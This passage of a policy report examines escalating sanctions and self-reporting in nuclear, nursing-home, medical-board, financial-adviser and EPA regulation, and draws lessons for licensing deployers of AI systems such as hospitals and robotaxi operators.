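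However, an agency can use a mixture of tools without escalating, for example by inspecting, educating and fining a company in the same month. The underlying studies are also uneven. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) calls the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues diligent but notes that most of its tests have limits, and an evidence map from the research organization 3ie gives it a low confidence rating. The review supports giving a licensing regulator several sanctions, but it doesn't establish the order in which to use them.

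### Nuclear reactors and the action matrix

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves its inspectors much less room for judgment than Ayres and Braithwaite would. Since 2000 it has used an "action matrix", a table that assigns each reactor to one of five columns according to its safety performance. According to NRC documents, the matrix is meant to make the agency's actions objective, predictable and transparent. Every quarter, the agency combines its inspectors' findings with nearly two dozen performance indicators that plant owners submit, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024) by Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

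The NRC gives each finding or indicator a color for its importance to safety: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, issued in May 2026, contains a version of the matrix.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings the owner identified itself | Normal inspections; the owner fixes its own problems |
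| 2 | Other white results | The owner analyzes the causes and the NRC inspects that analysis |
| 3 | One yellow result | A broader inspection, a check for safety culture problems and normally a public meeting |
| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | An outside review of safety culture, a much larger inspection and a meeting with the commissioners |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The most serious response, which can include an order to shut down |

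A single red finding moves a reactor straight to Column 4, however cooperative its owner has been. This answers the objection that a pyramid starts too gently for catastrophic risks. Under the manual, an official who wants to depart from the prescribed response needs approval from the NRC's top staff executive, who must then inform the commissioners. Owners can therefore predict the response to a yellow finding, and the agency can't easily back down, which addresses a weakness of the escalation model discussed earlier.

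Owners also can't leave a column just by improving their numbers. If an indicator returns to green before the NRC has completed its extra inspection, the agency issues a substitute finding of the original color, which keeps the reactor in its column until the inspection is completed satisfactorily. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to a hospital whose error rate fell the month after a warning, since the hospital might have had easier patients that month, or its doctors might have been checking the model more carefully for a while.

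When results worsened at an Arizona plant, its owner, Arizona Public Service, at first blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group. Moving a reactor to Column 2 brought more inspectors, who found more such events. Performance fell through Columns 3 and 4 before the owner replaced the plant's senior managers. The extra inspection therefore both punished the owner and produced the evidence that its explanation was wrong. But the owner took a long time to accept that evidence, and nobody can say whether an earlier threat of shutdown would have changed the managers' minds.

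Some reactors stayed under extra oversight for much of the system's first decade. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculates that Oconee Unit 1 in South Carolina spent 67.5 percent of quarters outside Column 1, and Cooper in Nebraska 65 percent. These reactors were the worst on the list, so they are weak evidence about the typical plant. But they suggest that an owner can tolerate the lighter forms of extra oversight for years, as long as its performance never becomes bad enough to trigger the heavier ones.

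No study cited here compares similar reactors with and without the matrix, so the matrix's effect on safety is unknown. Its rules may also change soon. Hale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight that would apply to existing plants.

### Nursing homes that comply and relapse

American nursing homes face a faster sequence of sanctions, with fixed deadlines. CMS, which also oversees clinical laboratories, certifies homes to receive payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the government insurance programs for older and poorer people. States issue the operating licenses, but few homes could survive long without federal money, so losing certification has much the same effect as losing the license.

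State inspectors visit each nursing home at least every 15 months and rate any deficiency by how serious and how widespread it is. The home submits a plan of correction, and CMS can fine the home per day or per violation. If the home has not returned to substantial compliance after three months, CMS must stop paying for new residents. After six months, CMS must end the home's participation in Medicare and Medicaid. When residents are in immediate jeopardy, CMS must either end the home's participation within 23 days or install a temporary manager to remove the danger.

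Denying a nursing home payment for new residents is a useful middle step because current residents can stay. The home's income falls gradually as people leave and nobody replaces them, so the pressure grows without a sudden closure. A regulator of AI systems could similarly let a hospital keep using a model for its current patients but not for new ones, or stop a robotaxi company from adding cars. This makes sense only when the existing use is safe enough to continue.

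The deadlines restart whenever a home returns to compliance, which weakens them. A home that alternated five months out of compliance with one month in compliance would spend 20 of 24 months in violation without reaching the six-month limit, although it would lose payments for new residents during part of each cycle.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2007 on 63 nursing homes with histories of serious problems in four states. Almost half of them kept harming residents. They corrected their deficiencies for a while, sometimes after sanctions, and then inspectors found them deficient again. The auditors had chosen homes with bad records, so the proportion would be lower among nursing homes in general.

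CMS also keeps a "special focus" list of fewer than 100 nursing homes with persistently poor care, out of about 15,000. Inspectors visit these homes about twice as often as others, and each home is supposed either to improve and graduate or to lose its certification. In 2017 Kaiser Health News examined 528 homes that had graduated before 2014 and were still open, and found that slightly more than half had harmed residents or put them in serious jeopardy within the previous three years. Passing a few inspections was therefore poor evidence of lasting improvement. There was no comparison group, however, so the program may still have helped if the same homes would have done worse without it. In 2022 CMS said it would watch graduates closely for at least three years and consider ending the certification of listed homes that twice put residents in immediate jeopardy.

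Facilities are likely to relapse when compliance costs money every month. A factory that installs a filter has little reason to remove it, but a nursing home that hires more nurses before an inspection can let them go afterward. Many AI safeguards are also recurring expenses. A hospital could assign a second radiologist to check its model's results until the regulator lifted a restriction, then quietly move that person elsewhere. A regulator could respond by checking payrolls or system logs between inspections and by counting violations over several years, so that a brief return to compliance doesn't erase the record.

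### Closing facilities that people depend on

CMS has rarely used termination for poor care. The Government Accountability Office attributed this to concerns about whether residents could find another home nearby and about the trauma of moving them. Those are good reasons in any single case, because a frail resident may suffer more from a sudden move than from a few more months in a mediocre home, especially in a town that has no other. But they also make the threat of termination weakest for the homes that are hardest to replace.

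Regulators can get around this problem by separating the operator from the service. A temporary manager can run a nursing home while its residents stay in their rooms, and the Arizona nuclear plant changed its senior managers without closing. For some AI services the separation would be easier. A hospital that has kept enough radiologists can go back to having them read every scan, and robotaxi passengers can usually take another car. A license condition could require a deployer to maintain and test such a fallback before it starts relying on the system. This would cost money, but it would also make the threat of suspension credible, because the regulator could suspend the system without leaving patients without care.

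The fallback may disappear over time if nobody protects it. A hospital that has used a diagnostic model for ten years may no longer employ enough people who can do the work without it, so a regulator that was reluctant to suspend the hospital in the first year will probably find it much harder by then.

### Measuring violations by AI deployers

The three systems rely on violations that an inspector can recognize, such as a plant exceeding an emissions limit, a reactor's backup pump failing, or a nursing home leaving a resident's sores untreated. Even so, the EPA study had gaps in its pollution data, and the NRC needs a long procedure to decide what color to assign a finding. A regulator could easily check whether an AI deployer such as a hospital kept its logs, used the approved version of a model, limited it to the approved patients, and had a doctor review the results. It would be much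 harder to determine whether the model missed more cancers than a radiologist would have, partly because some of those cancers will not be discovered for years.

HOPE improved mainly what it monitored. An AI regulator could try to avoid this problem by linking a model's results to cancer registries or police crash reports, and weighting violations by their likely harm, as the NRC does with its color ratings. The NRC can draw on decades of engineering experience to judge how much a broken pump raises the risk of an accident. Nobody has comparable experience with most AI failures, so the first color ratings for AI would be partly guesswork.

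The EPA's main reason for escalating penalties does seem to apply to AI. Repair costs differ greatly among deployers, partly because some build their own systems and others buy them, and a regulator will rarely know those costs. Starting with modest penalties and raising them for deployers that delay would get the cheap repairs done early without imposing ruinous fines on everyone. But if a hospital can't get a repair at any price, raising its fine helps only if it leads the hospital to stop using the model.

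A deployer's record of repeat violations may also mean less than a factory's. One faulty vendor update could put hundreds of hospitals in violation at once, and a second could make them all repeat offenders. An AI regulator would need to record which model and version caused each violation, so that it could escalate sanctions against hospitals that ignored a known fault, but not against those that only shared a supplier.

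An AI regulator would also need to act faster than the EPA. If a high priority violator has a steady 17.5 percent chance of investing in a repair each quarter, the average wait is almost six quarters. In that time a vendor might replace a diagnostic model several times, and a large hospital network might use the model on hundreds of thousands of patients. The regulator could still raise the pressure until the operator makes a repair, as the EPA does, but it would need to do so over days or weeks, and to restrict the system immediately when the fault is dangerous.

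## Licensed professions: records of discipline and repeat offending

Doctors often reoffend after a sanction, as nursing homes do. Of 4,061 American doctors whom state medical boards first disciplined between 2011 and 2015, 35 percent received another sanction within five years. The boards can restrict, suspend or revoke a license, as a regulator of AI deployers could, and national records of their decisions go back decades. But most board members are doctors, and they have let some dangerous colleagues keep practicing.

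### From complaint to sanction

A case usually begins with a complaint from a patient, a colleague, a hospital or a government agency. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024) reports that in the typical state, a doctor working as a consultant first judges whether the complaint describes improper practice. If it does, investigators collect patient records and interview witnesses, and another doctor or a panel made up mostly of doctors decides whether to go further. The medical board's lawyer then either sends a private warning or brings formal charges and starts negotiating a settlement.

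If the case doesn't settle, it goes to a hearing that resembles a trial. Some boards hear the evidence themselves, while others let an administrative law judge hear it and recommend a decision. The board makes the final decision on what happened, whether the doctor violated the state's medical practice act, and what the sanction should be. Doctors hold a majority on nearly every board, and only Rhode Island's lacks a majority of medical professionals. A court can overturn a sanction as arbitrary but can't make it harsher.

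The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the boards' national association, describes the sanctions in *About Physician Discipline*. A reprimand is a warning. A doctor on probation keeps practicing while the board monitors the license for a set period. The board may require a course or restrict the license, such as by removing the right to prescribe drugs. It can also suspend or revoke the license in that state. If patients face immediate harm, it can suspend the license before it finishes investigating. In Oregon, a doctor can also agree to withdraw from practice temporarily, according to the Oregon Medical Board's *Complaint and Investigation Process*.

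Settlements are common. From July 2025 to April 2026, the Oregon Medical Board issued 24 actions, all of them agreements with the doctor. A settlement saves the board time and money, but the doctor's side negotiates the statement of facts, so the public record may leave out the worst of what happened.

Allensworth and Gallagher report that about 2 percent of complaints against doctors lead to public discipline. Many complaints probably deserve no action, but boards take about eight private actions for every public one, so they evidently find something wrong in many cases that patients never hear about.

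### How often disciplined doctors offend again

The 35 percent figure comes from *Physician Discipline* (Arnhart, Wenghofer and colleagues, 2023), which used FSMB's national data to study whether remedial education prevents further offenses. The boards had ordered 36 percent of the doctors to take a course. The published percentages imply that about 27 percent of the doctors ordered to take a course were sanctioned again, compared with about 40 percent of the rest.

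Almanac's *The Likelihood That Remedial Continuing Medical Education (CME) Reduces Disciplinary Recidivism* (2024) estimates an odds ratio of 0.597 for another sanction, after adjusting for several characteristics of the doctors. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 40 percent chance of another sanction means odds of 0.67. Multiplying by 0.597 gives odds of 0.40, or a probability of about 28 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.513 to 0.696, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

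Selection is a more serious problem, because boards choose which doctors to send on courses. A course makes much more sense for a doctor whose knowledge is out of date than for one who sells prescriptions. Suppose courses have no effect. Suppose also that 60 percent of disciplined doctors have gaps in their knowledge and a quarter of them reoffend, while the other 40 percent are dishonest and half of them reoffend. If 92 percent of the doctors on courses come from the first group, 27 percent of those who take a course will reoffend, compared with about 40 percent of those who don't, which are the same percentages as in the study. Adjusting for age or specialty would not remove this bias unless the adjustment also captured what the board knew about the offense.

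*Addressing Recidivism* (2022), a journal editorial, describes a study by CPEP, an organization that assesses and educates doctors. The study examined more than 2,000 chart reviews and found that doctors who completed an assessment and education program before monitoring were less likely to keep giving substandard care. Reviewing charts is better than counting sanctions because it measures care directly. But the doctors who completed the program may already have differed from those who didn't.

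A randomized trial could settle the question. Staff of PBI Education, a company that sells remedial courses, argue in *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* (2022) that returning disciplined doctors to practice without help would endanger patients. A board could still give every doctor some help by randomly assigning them to one of two courses, or to a course with or without extra monitoring.

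Grant and Alfred (2007) found that 9.7 percent of doctors reoffended after mild sanctions, compared with more than 20 percent after medium or severe ones. Worse offenders get heavier sanctions, so this difference is weak evidence about whether harsher sanctions reduce reoffending. California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses* reports that boards differed widely in how severely they punished similar violations. Researchers could use those differences to compare similar doctors who received different sanctions, although a stricter board may also be more likely to catch the next offense.

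Washington State's medical commission reports a much lower rate. In *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022), it found that 66 of the 975 doctors and physician assistants it disciplined between 2008 and 2020, or 6.8 percent, faced discipline again. The lower rate may not mean that Washington's sanctions work better than other states', because someone first disciplined in 2019 had very little time to reoffend before the study ended, and one state's records can miss what a doctor does after moving to another.

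In Washington, 48 percent of repeat discipline resulted from failure to comply with an earlier order. An order with more conditions gives a doctor more ways to violate it, so the rate of repeat offending partly reflects how many conditions the board imposes. An AI deployer with twelve license conditions would probably have more recorded violations than one with three, even if their systems were equally safe. Since 2017, Washington has assigned each disciplined doctor a compliance officer who explains the order and checks in regularly, which should at least reduce violations caused by misunderstanding.

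The commission was also slow to discipline repeat offenders. An average of 7.3 years passed between a complaint and the first disciplinary action, and by then the offenders had received an average of 3.2 complaints.

PBI did its own follow-up of people who had passed its courses in California between 2010 and 2014. The company excluded 87 of them because no public document explained why they had taken the course, which left 210. Over the next 6 to 11 years, 6 people repeated the same misconduct, 14 committed a different kind, and another 28 had some other dealing with their regulator, such as surrendering a license. The repeat rate is therefore 3 percent if only the same misconduct counts, 10 percent if any misconduct counts, and 23 percent if all three groups count. The lower figures probably make the courses look more effective than they are, because people who surrendered their licenses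 had less opportunity to reoffend and PBI left out anyone who failed its courses.

### Why some boards act more than others

In *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, Law and Hansen (2009) studied 65 boards in four years between 1993 and 2003. They compared each board with itself over time to control for lasting differences between states, such as a larger share of bad doctors. When a board gained the power to discipline doctors without consulting other parts of the state government, its yearly actions rose by 1.66 per 1,000 doctors, or 23.5 percent of the average. One more full-time employee per 1,000 doctors was associated with 0.28 more actions, and one more board member per 1,000 doctors with 1.14 more.

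The boards' independence was from the state, not from the medical profession. It led to more restrictions but had no significant effect on how many licenses the boards removed. This is evidence against blaming leniency entirely on self-regulation, since boards disciplined more doctors when politicians had less control over them. The share of members who were not doctors made no significant difference, but these members never had a majority on any board, so the data can't show what would happen if they could outvote the doctors.

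State medical boards discipline doctors at very different rates. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Oshel and Steinbrook counted actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practice, such as suspensions and revocations. They left out probation because they consider most of its conditions unenforceable. Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors, about eleven times neighboring Indiana's rate of 0.17. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that doctors in one state behave worse than those in another, so the gap probably reflects differences between the boards.

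A higher rate is not necessarily better. If every board had matched Ohio's rate, there would have been 2,803 serious actions in 2023 instead of 1,196, but nobody knows whether patients would have been safer. A board that deals with problems early might need fewer suspensions. Rates also change quickly. Kentucky's board ranked first for 2017 to 2019, when it took 134 serious actions, but it took only 87 from 2021 to 2023. The pandemic may explain some of that fall. Public Citizen acknowledged in an older edition of its report, *Ranking of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions*, that it could not tell whether a low-ranked board was short of money or preferred lighter discipline.

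### Strict about entry and lenient about misconduct

For her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn’t Work*, she found that boards keep newcomers out and protect members who misbehave. Cosmetology boards, for example, tried to take control of African-style hair braiding, which reduced the number of licensed braiders and raised prices. Yet boards often protected the careers of "manifestly dangerous and incompetent providers".

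Both habits suit the existing members of a profession. Keeping newcomers out reduces competition, while expelling a colleague is unpleasant and brings board members little benefit. Allensworth's method is good for learning how board members think, but it can't establish how often they are too lenient.

Allensworth and Gallagher compared 264 medical discipline cases in Tennessee with 218 in the United Kingdom, where a separate tribunal has taken over such cases. Its panels usually have a lawyer as chair, one doctor and one member of the public. The outcome stopped the doctor from practicing in 56 percent of the Tennessee cases and 88 percent of the British ones. In sexual misconduct cases the figures were 67 and 95 percent.

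The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. British investigators can close a minor case with a warning or an agreed change in the doctor's practice, so the tribunal sees mainly serious cases. It would therefore impose heavier sanctions even if its panels were as forgiving as Tennessee's. Tennessee also took serious public action against a larger share of its doctors, about 0.02 percent a year compared with 0.008 percent in Britain. Allensworth and Gallagher reply that misconduct is probably more common in Tennessee, where doctors have more to gain from selling prescriptions or performing unnecessary surgery.

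Evidence from outside the boards is more convincing. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians* covers doctors reported to a national data bank for sexual misconduct between 2003 and 2013. Some had lost hospital privileges over it, and others had malpractice payments made on their behalf. Medical boards did not discipline two-thirds of these doctors for the misconduct.

A case from Tennessee shows how a restriction can fail. In 2014, the board put a doctor on probation after he faced drug-dealing charges, and took away his authority to prescribe controlled drugs. While on probation, he sold prescriptions written in a partner's name, and he later pleaded guilty to two federal felonies. In 2019, a panel of three, including two practicing doctors, gave him back his license with fewer restrictions than before. The member who led the discussion, and who concluded that the doctor had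 "a good heart", was on his second day in the job and had not received a copy of the rules.

Allensworth and Gallagher propose giving disciplinary decisions to a tribunal for all the professions, with a lawyer, a layperson and a member of the relevant profession on each panel. The state would pay and train the panelists and publish guidance on sanctions, and private settlements would end. Sanctions would depend on the person's fitness to practice. A doctor who is fit now would get a reprimand, one who is fit only under conditions would get probation, and one who could become fit later would get a suspension. Those who will probably never be fit would lose their licenses.

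*What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards consider revoking the licenses of doctors who keep committing lesser violations after attempts to help them. Boards would need to keep records of all complaints, including those that led to no action.

### The boards' side

Boards have some good answers to these criticisms, including heavy workloads and limited funding. The North Carolina Medical Board opened 3,938 cases and closed 3,842 in 2025, both records. Its annual investigations have risen by more than 70 percent since 2020, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Most boards depend on license fees and on members who receive little or no pay and have their own practices to run. Allensworth and Gallagher blame the professionals on boards for keeping fees low, but state governments have contributed to the shortage of money.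 Law and Hansen report that the number of medical boards whose revenues the state taxed rose from 13 in 1993 to 22 in 2003.

Boards can also argue that only doctors are qualified to judge other doctors. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* reviews 3,128 disciplinary proceedings in the five most populous states. Negligence made up 28.7 percent of the offenses, poor record-keeping 14.9 percent and inappropriate relations with patients 3 percent. Allensworth and Gallagher think that one doctor on the panel, with expert witnesses when needed, would provide enough medical knowledge, because most cases involve nontechnical misconduct or obvious lapses. They are probably right about cases such as a doctor selling prescriptions, but a disputed diagnosis is harder to judge, and negligence seems too common for such cases to be rare.

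Leniency has some justification too. A board that revokes a license wastes years of training if the doctor could have improved, and patients may have to travel farther for care. Harsher boards might also discourage doctors from seeking treatment for their own illnesses, because doctors fear questions about their health when they renew their licenses.

### Financial advisers who change firms

Financial advisers have a similar problem with repeat offending. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, followed all registered advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, which could be a settled customer complaint or a regulatory or criminal penalty. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. A record is therefore a useful warning, though this finding doesn't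 show that sanctions failed to deter them.

Employers acted on the warning more firmly than many medical boards do. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. Of those who lost their jobs, 44 percent found another in the industry within a year, usually at a firm where misconduct was more common. Misconduct was concentrated in firms that served ordinary households and in counties with older, less educated and wealthier populations. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in customers who don't check an adviser's history, although anyone can look it up online for free.

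OSHA's press releases made other employers safer, but publicity seems to protect customers less when they don't read it. Doctors with bad records tend to end up treating patients with few alternatives, such as prisoners. An AI vendor that lost its contracts with large hospitals might sell the same diagnostic model to small clinics that have nobody to test it. A license that applied to every deployment could prevent this if regulators shared their records. FSMB already alerts medical boards within 24 hours when another state disciplines one of their doctors.

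### When the licensee is a company

Medical boards license people, which becomes a problem when software contributes to a decision. FSMB's (2024) AI guidance emphasizes human accountability, and Law360 reports that it holds doctors responsible even when a hospital supplies the AI. If a faulty model misled a thousand doctors, the boards could open a thousand cases but would have no power over the vendor that could fix the model. Each doctor might also reasonably argue that they had followed a tool the hospital approved.

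Medical boards are now deciding how to respond. In May 2026, a new group began drafting recommendations for them, according to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026). Meanwhile, Utah's AI office is running a pilot program in which AI renews prescriptions. According to Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, eleven organizations have asked medical boards to oppose such systems until their legality and safety have been reviewed. Their letter, Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), warns that injured patients may struggle to find out who is responsible.

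The American Medical Association's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal submitted in March, calls for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". An operating license would instead belong to the deployer, such as a hospital, and could exist alongside doctors' own licenses. A regulator could then act against the hospital for using a bad model, and a medical board could act against a doctor who ignored the model's obvious errors.

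A regulator could detect a pattern of errors much faster in an AI system that runs at scale than in one professional's work. A radiologist might read 15,000 scans a year, while a model used across a large hospital network might read 2 million, passing the radiologist's yearly total in less than three days. If the regulator received the results, it could measure the model's error rate, at least for errors that doctors catch quickly, without waiting years for patients to complain. But if the first sanction took 7.3 years, as it did among Washington's repeat offenders, the model would have read more than 14 million scans by then.

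A repaired model is also easier to test than a doctor who has taken a course. The company can run the model on thousands of old scans before returning it to service, while a board may need years to find out whether a doctor has improved. But testing the model doesn't measure the company's honesty. If managers hid a fault, as the Tennessee doctor hid behind his partner's name, retraining the model would not fix the main problem. Before lifting the suspension, the regulator would have to restrict what the managers could do or require the company to replace them.

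Companies can escape their records more easily than doctors can. A doctor keeps the same name and medical training after moving to another state, but a company can sell its model to a new firm and close. A useful disciplinary record would therefore have to follow the model and the people who ran it as well as the company.

Impartial judges would be hard to find for a different reason. There are so many doctors that a medical board can usually find a member who has never met the accused. Only a few companies run robotaxis, and most experts on them have probably worked for one of those companies or a competitor. A competitor's former employee might be too harsh, since a suspension would bring the competitor more passengers, or too lenient, for fear that the same rule would apply to the competitor next. Allensworth and Gallagher's panel would help, because the lawyer and the layperson could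 outvote the expert, but they would still rely on the expert to tell them whether the company had fixed the fault.

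## When the threat of sanctions brings out reports and when it suppresses them

Medical boards learn of most misconduct from other people's complaints. Regulators that oversee thousands of factories or flights also want companies and pilots to report themselves, and offer lighter penalties to those who do. These regulators' experience helps test the earlier argument that an operator reports only when reporting would hurt it less than staying silent.

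### The EPA's offer to companies that report themselves

The brewing company Coors audited its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure, although the state would never have discovered the violation on its own. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues write in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2002) that cases like this led to calls to protect companies that audit themselves. Several states made audit documents confidential or gave companies immunity. The EPA responded more cautiously with its Audit Policy in 1995.

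An EPA penalty generally has two parts, one for the gravity of the violation and one that takes back what the company gained from it. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays nothing for gravity. A company that meets every condition except finding the violation through an audit or compliance system pays a quarter of the gravity penalty. The EPA can still collect the gain in either case. It also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that qualifies.

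The company must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days of discovery. The 21 days start when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. The company usually has 60 days from discovery to correct the problem, and it must also prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. It gets no discount if a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway, or if the company found it through monitoring that the law already required. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, may have created an imminent danger or broke an earlier order. It also excludes repeat violations, defined as a closely related violation at the same site within three years or a pattern across the company's sites within five.

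A discount that also covered the gain would be easy to exploit. Pfaff and colleagues imagine a firm that knows the EPA checks its smokestack every December. The firm could turn off its exhaust scrubber in January, "discover" the problem in November and keep the savings. A hospital could similarly stop having a radiologist check its diagnostic model, then "discover" the lapse before an inspection, so an amnesty for AI deployers would need a similar exception.

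### Whether inspections lead companies to disclose

Some evidence suggests that companies come forward when they expect to be caught. Toffel and Short's earlier research on the EPA's Audit Policy, summarized in their paper *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007), found that plants were more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or when the EPA had targeted them with a program that encouraged disclosure. In one such program, the agency wrote to small steel mills inviting them to disclose before it increased inspections.

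In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Stafford (2007) found a similar pattern among about 631,000 sites that handle hazardous waste. The more often regulators had inspected a site over the previous five years, the more likely it was to disclose a violation. Sites not inspected in that time, almost 90 percent of the total, were less likely to disclose.

In *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, Stretesky found no such link. He compared 551 companies that used the policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 that the EPA had caught. The disclosers had received more than twice as many inspections per facility over the previous two years, 0.89 against 0.37. But they were larger, and more of them had broken the law that makes companies tell local authorities about hazardous chemicals. After Stretesky adjusted for these and other differences, one more inspection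 per facility multiplied the odds of disclosure by only 1.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.16. He concluded that more enforcement does little to increase self-reporting.

That conclusion goes further than his design allows, because inspections also help the EPA catch violators. Suppose that 10 companies in a region disclose violations and inspectors catch 100 others. If doubling the inspections raised those numbers to 20 and 200, the ratio would stay the same, and Stretesky's comparison would show no effect even though twice as many companies had come forward. The comparison also leaves out violators that neither disclosed nor got caught, which are the ones a regulator most needs to persuade.

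The type of violation may matter too. In another study, cited by Toffel and Short, Stretesky and Gabriel looked only at Clean Air Act violations and found more disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections. Inspectors may be a more credible threat to a plant with a faulty smokestack than to an office that forgot to file a form.

Formal sanctions can also fail when disclosure has consequences that the regulator doesn't control. Pfarrer and coauthors studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected their published earnings. Companies were more likely to do this in response to informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely to do it in response to formal sanctions. Investors may sue a company that corrects its earnings, and a lighter fine would not protect it from those lawsuits. A hospital that disclosed cancers missed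 by a model would have the same worry about being sued by patients.

### What companies choose to disclose

Most violations that companies disclosed in the policy's early years were minor. Pfaff and colleagues compared cases under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with violations that the EPA detected itself. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations but only 17 percent of the detected ones. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in cases the EPA decided internally and $527,236 in cases it took to court. Disclosed violations usually drew lower fines even when compared with detected violations of the same law.

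In one case that the EPA publicized, the telephone company GTE had failed to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. The EPA waived the $2.38 million part of the fine that was based on the gravity of the violations, and GTE paid the $52,264 part based on its savings, about 2 percent of the full fine.

Pfaff and colleagues show why companies are most likely to disclose such violations. A company that discloses pays only the part of the fine based on its gain, while one that stays silent pays the whole fine if it gets caught. Disclosure is therefore cheaper when the chance of getting caught is greater than the gain's share of the fine. GTE's gain was about 2 percent of its fine, so disclosure made sense if the chance of getting caught was higher than that. For a company whose savings from not installing a filter made up half the fine, the chance would have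 to be above 50 percent. The size of the fine makes no difference in this calculation. The researchers couldn't test the explanation properly with the EPA's data, but in five of seven other cases with the necessary figures, the gain was also 2 percent of the fine or less.

This creates a dilemma for an AI regulator, because many of the worst violations, such as running a model without human review, would save deployers a lot of money. If the regulator waives only the gravity penalty, a hospital that dropped the review has little reason to disclose it. If the regulator waives the whole fine, the hospital can profit by dropping the review on purpose and confessing later. The regulator could avoid this dilemma by detecting more of these violations or, as the formal models suggested, by adding a separate penalty for concealment.

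The policy's exclusions probably also explain some of the pattern. A factory can't claim the discount if it found the excess emissions through legally required monitoring or if its leak caused serious harm. Pfaff and colleagues doubt that required monitoring explains much, because the EPA still detects many emissions violations that such monitoring missed. They also suggest that companies may confess to small violations to distract the agency from large ones.

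Later disclosures were more varied. Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations* reports that companies and other organizations have used the policy at nearly 28,000 facilities since 1995. About 55 percent of the violations fell under the chemical reporting law and 17 percent under the Clean Air Act, compared with 72 percent and less than 1 percent in the data that Pfaff and colleagues used.

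The EPA has not always checked the disclosures it receives. Its online system automatically closes simple chemical reporting cases without a penalty. The agency is supposed to check other disclosures for crimes and imminent dangers, but its inspector general found in 2022 that most regional offices did this inconsistently or not at all. An AI regulator that received thousands of reports about missing logs could similarly overlook a report about a dangerous model.

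### Whether companies improve after disclosing

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether disclosure leads to better performance. They matched 688 plants that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had not. The matched plants had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They then followed both groups for up to five years.

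After disclosing, plants had 20 percent fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks from ruptured tanks, than expected from the matched plants. That is about 0.35 fewer a year, from an average of 1.7. The reduction was 23 percent among plants with clean recent records but only 7 percent among those with a recent violation, and the smaller reduction could easily be due to chance.

Matching can't rule out that something else caused both the disclosure and the improvement. A new plant manager, for example, might order an audit and replace the old tanks in the same year. Plants also report their own accidental releases, so some of the decline could be underreporting, although a plant that has just started auditing itself would probably report more of its releases. In the version published later, Toffel and Short (2011) also found that disclosers complied better with regulations.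 That is weaker evidence, because regulators inspected those plants less and so had fewer chances to find violations.

The 2008 study found that inspections fell by 17 percent after disclosure, and that only plants with clean records benefited. Stafford found a much larger reduction at hazardous waste sites, and there the sites with poor records benefited most. Disclosure cut the chance of an inspection the next year from 15.3 percent to about 0.1 percent at a typical site with a poor record, and from 1.6 percent to about 0.1 percent at a typical site with a good one. Only about one site in 2,000 had disclosed anything, so these estimates depend on a few hundred cases. The studies also cover different laws and periods. Inspectors might skip the year after a disclosure and then return, which would lower Stafford's one-year figures sharply but have less effect over five years.

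If Stafford is right, disclosure could be an easy way for bad operators to avoid inspectors. A hospital might report that a log is incomplete to postpone a visit that would reveal a dangerous model. Toffel and Short's results suggest that regulators should reduce inspections only for disclosers with clean records, since those were the plants that improved.

The finding that companies disclose mostly trivial violations is compatible with the finding that some of them become safer. An audit may find both a missing form and a corroded tank, and the company can disclose the form and quietly replace the tank. Stafford describes a model by Friesen in which some facilities repair what their audits find without telling the regulator. If companies do this, the policy's main benefit is that it makes them look for problems, and their disclosures are a poor guide to what they found. Inspections could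 lead to more audits and more disclosures while companies still leave the most serious violations out of their reports.

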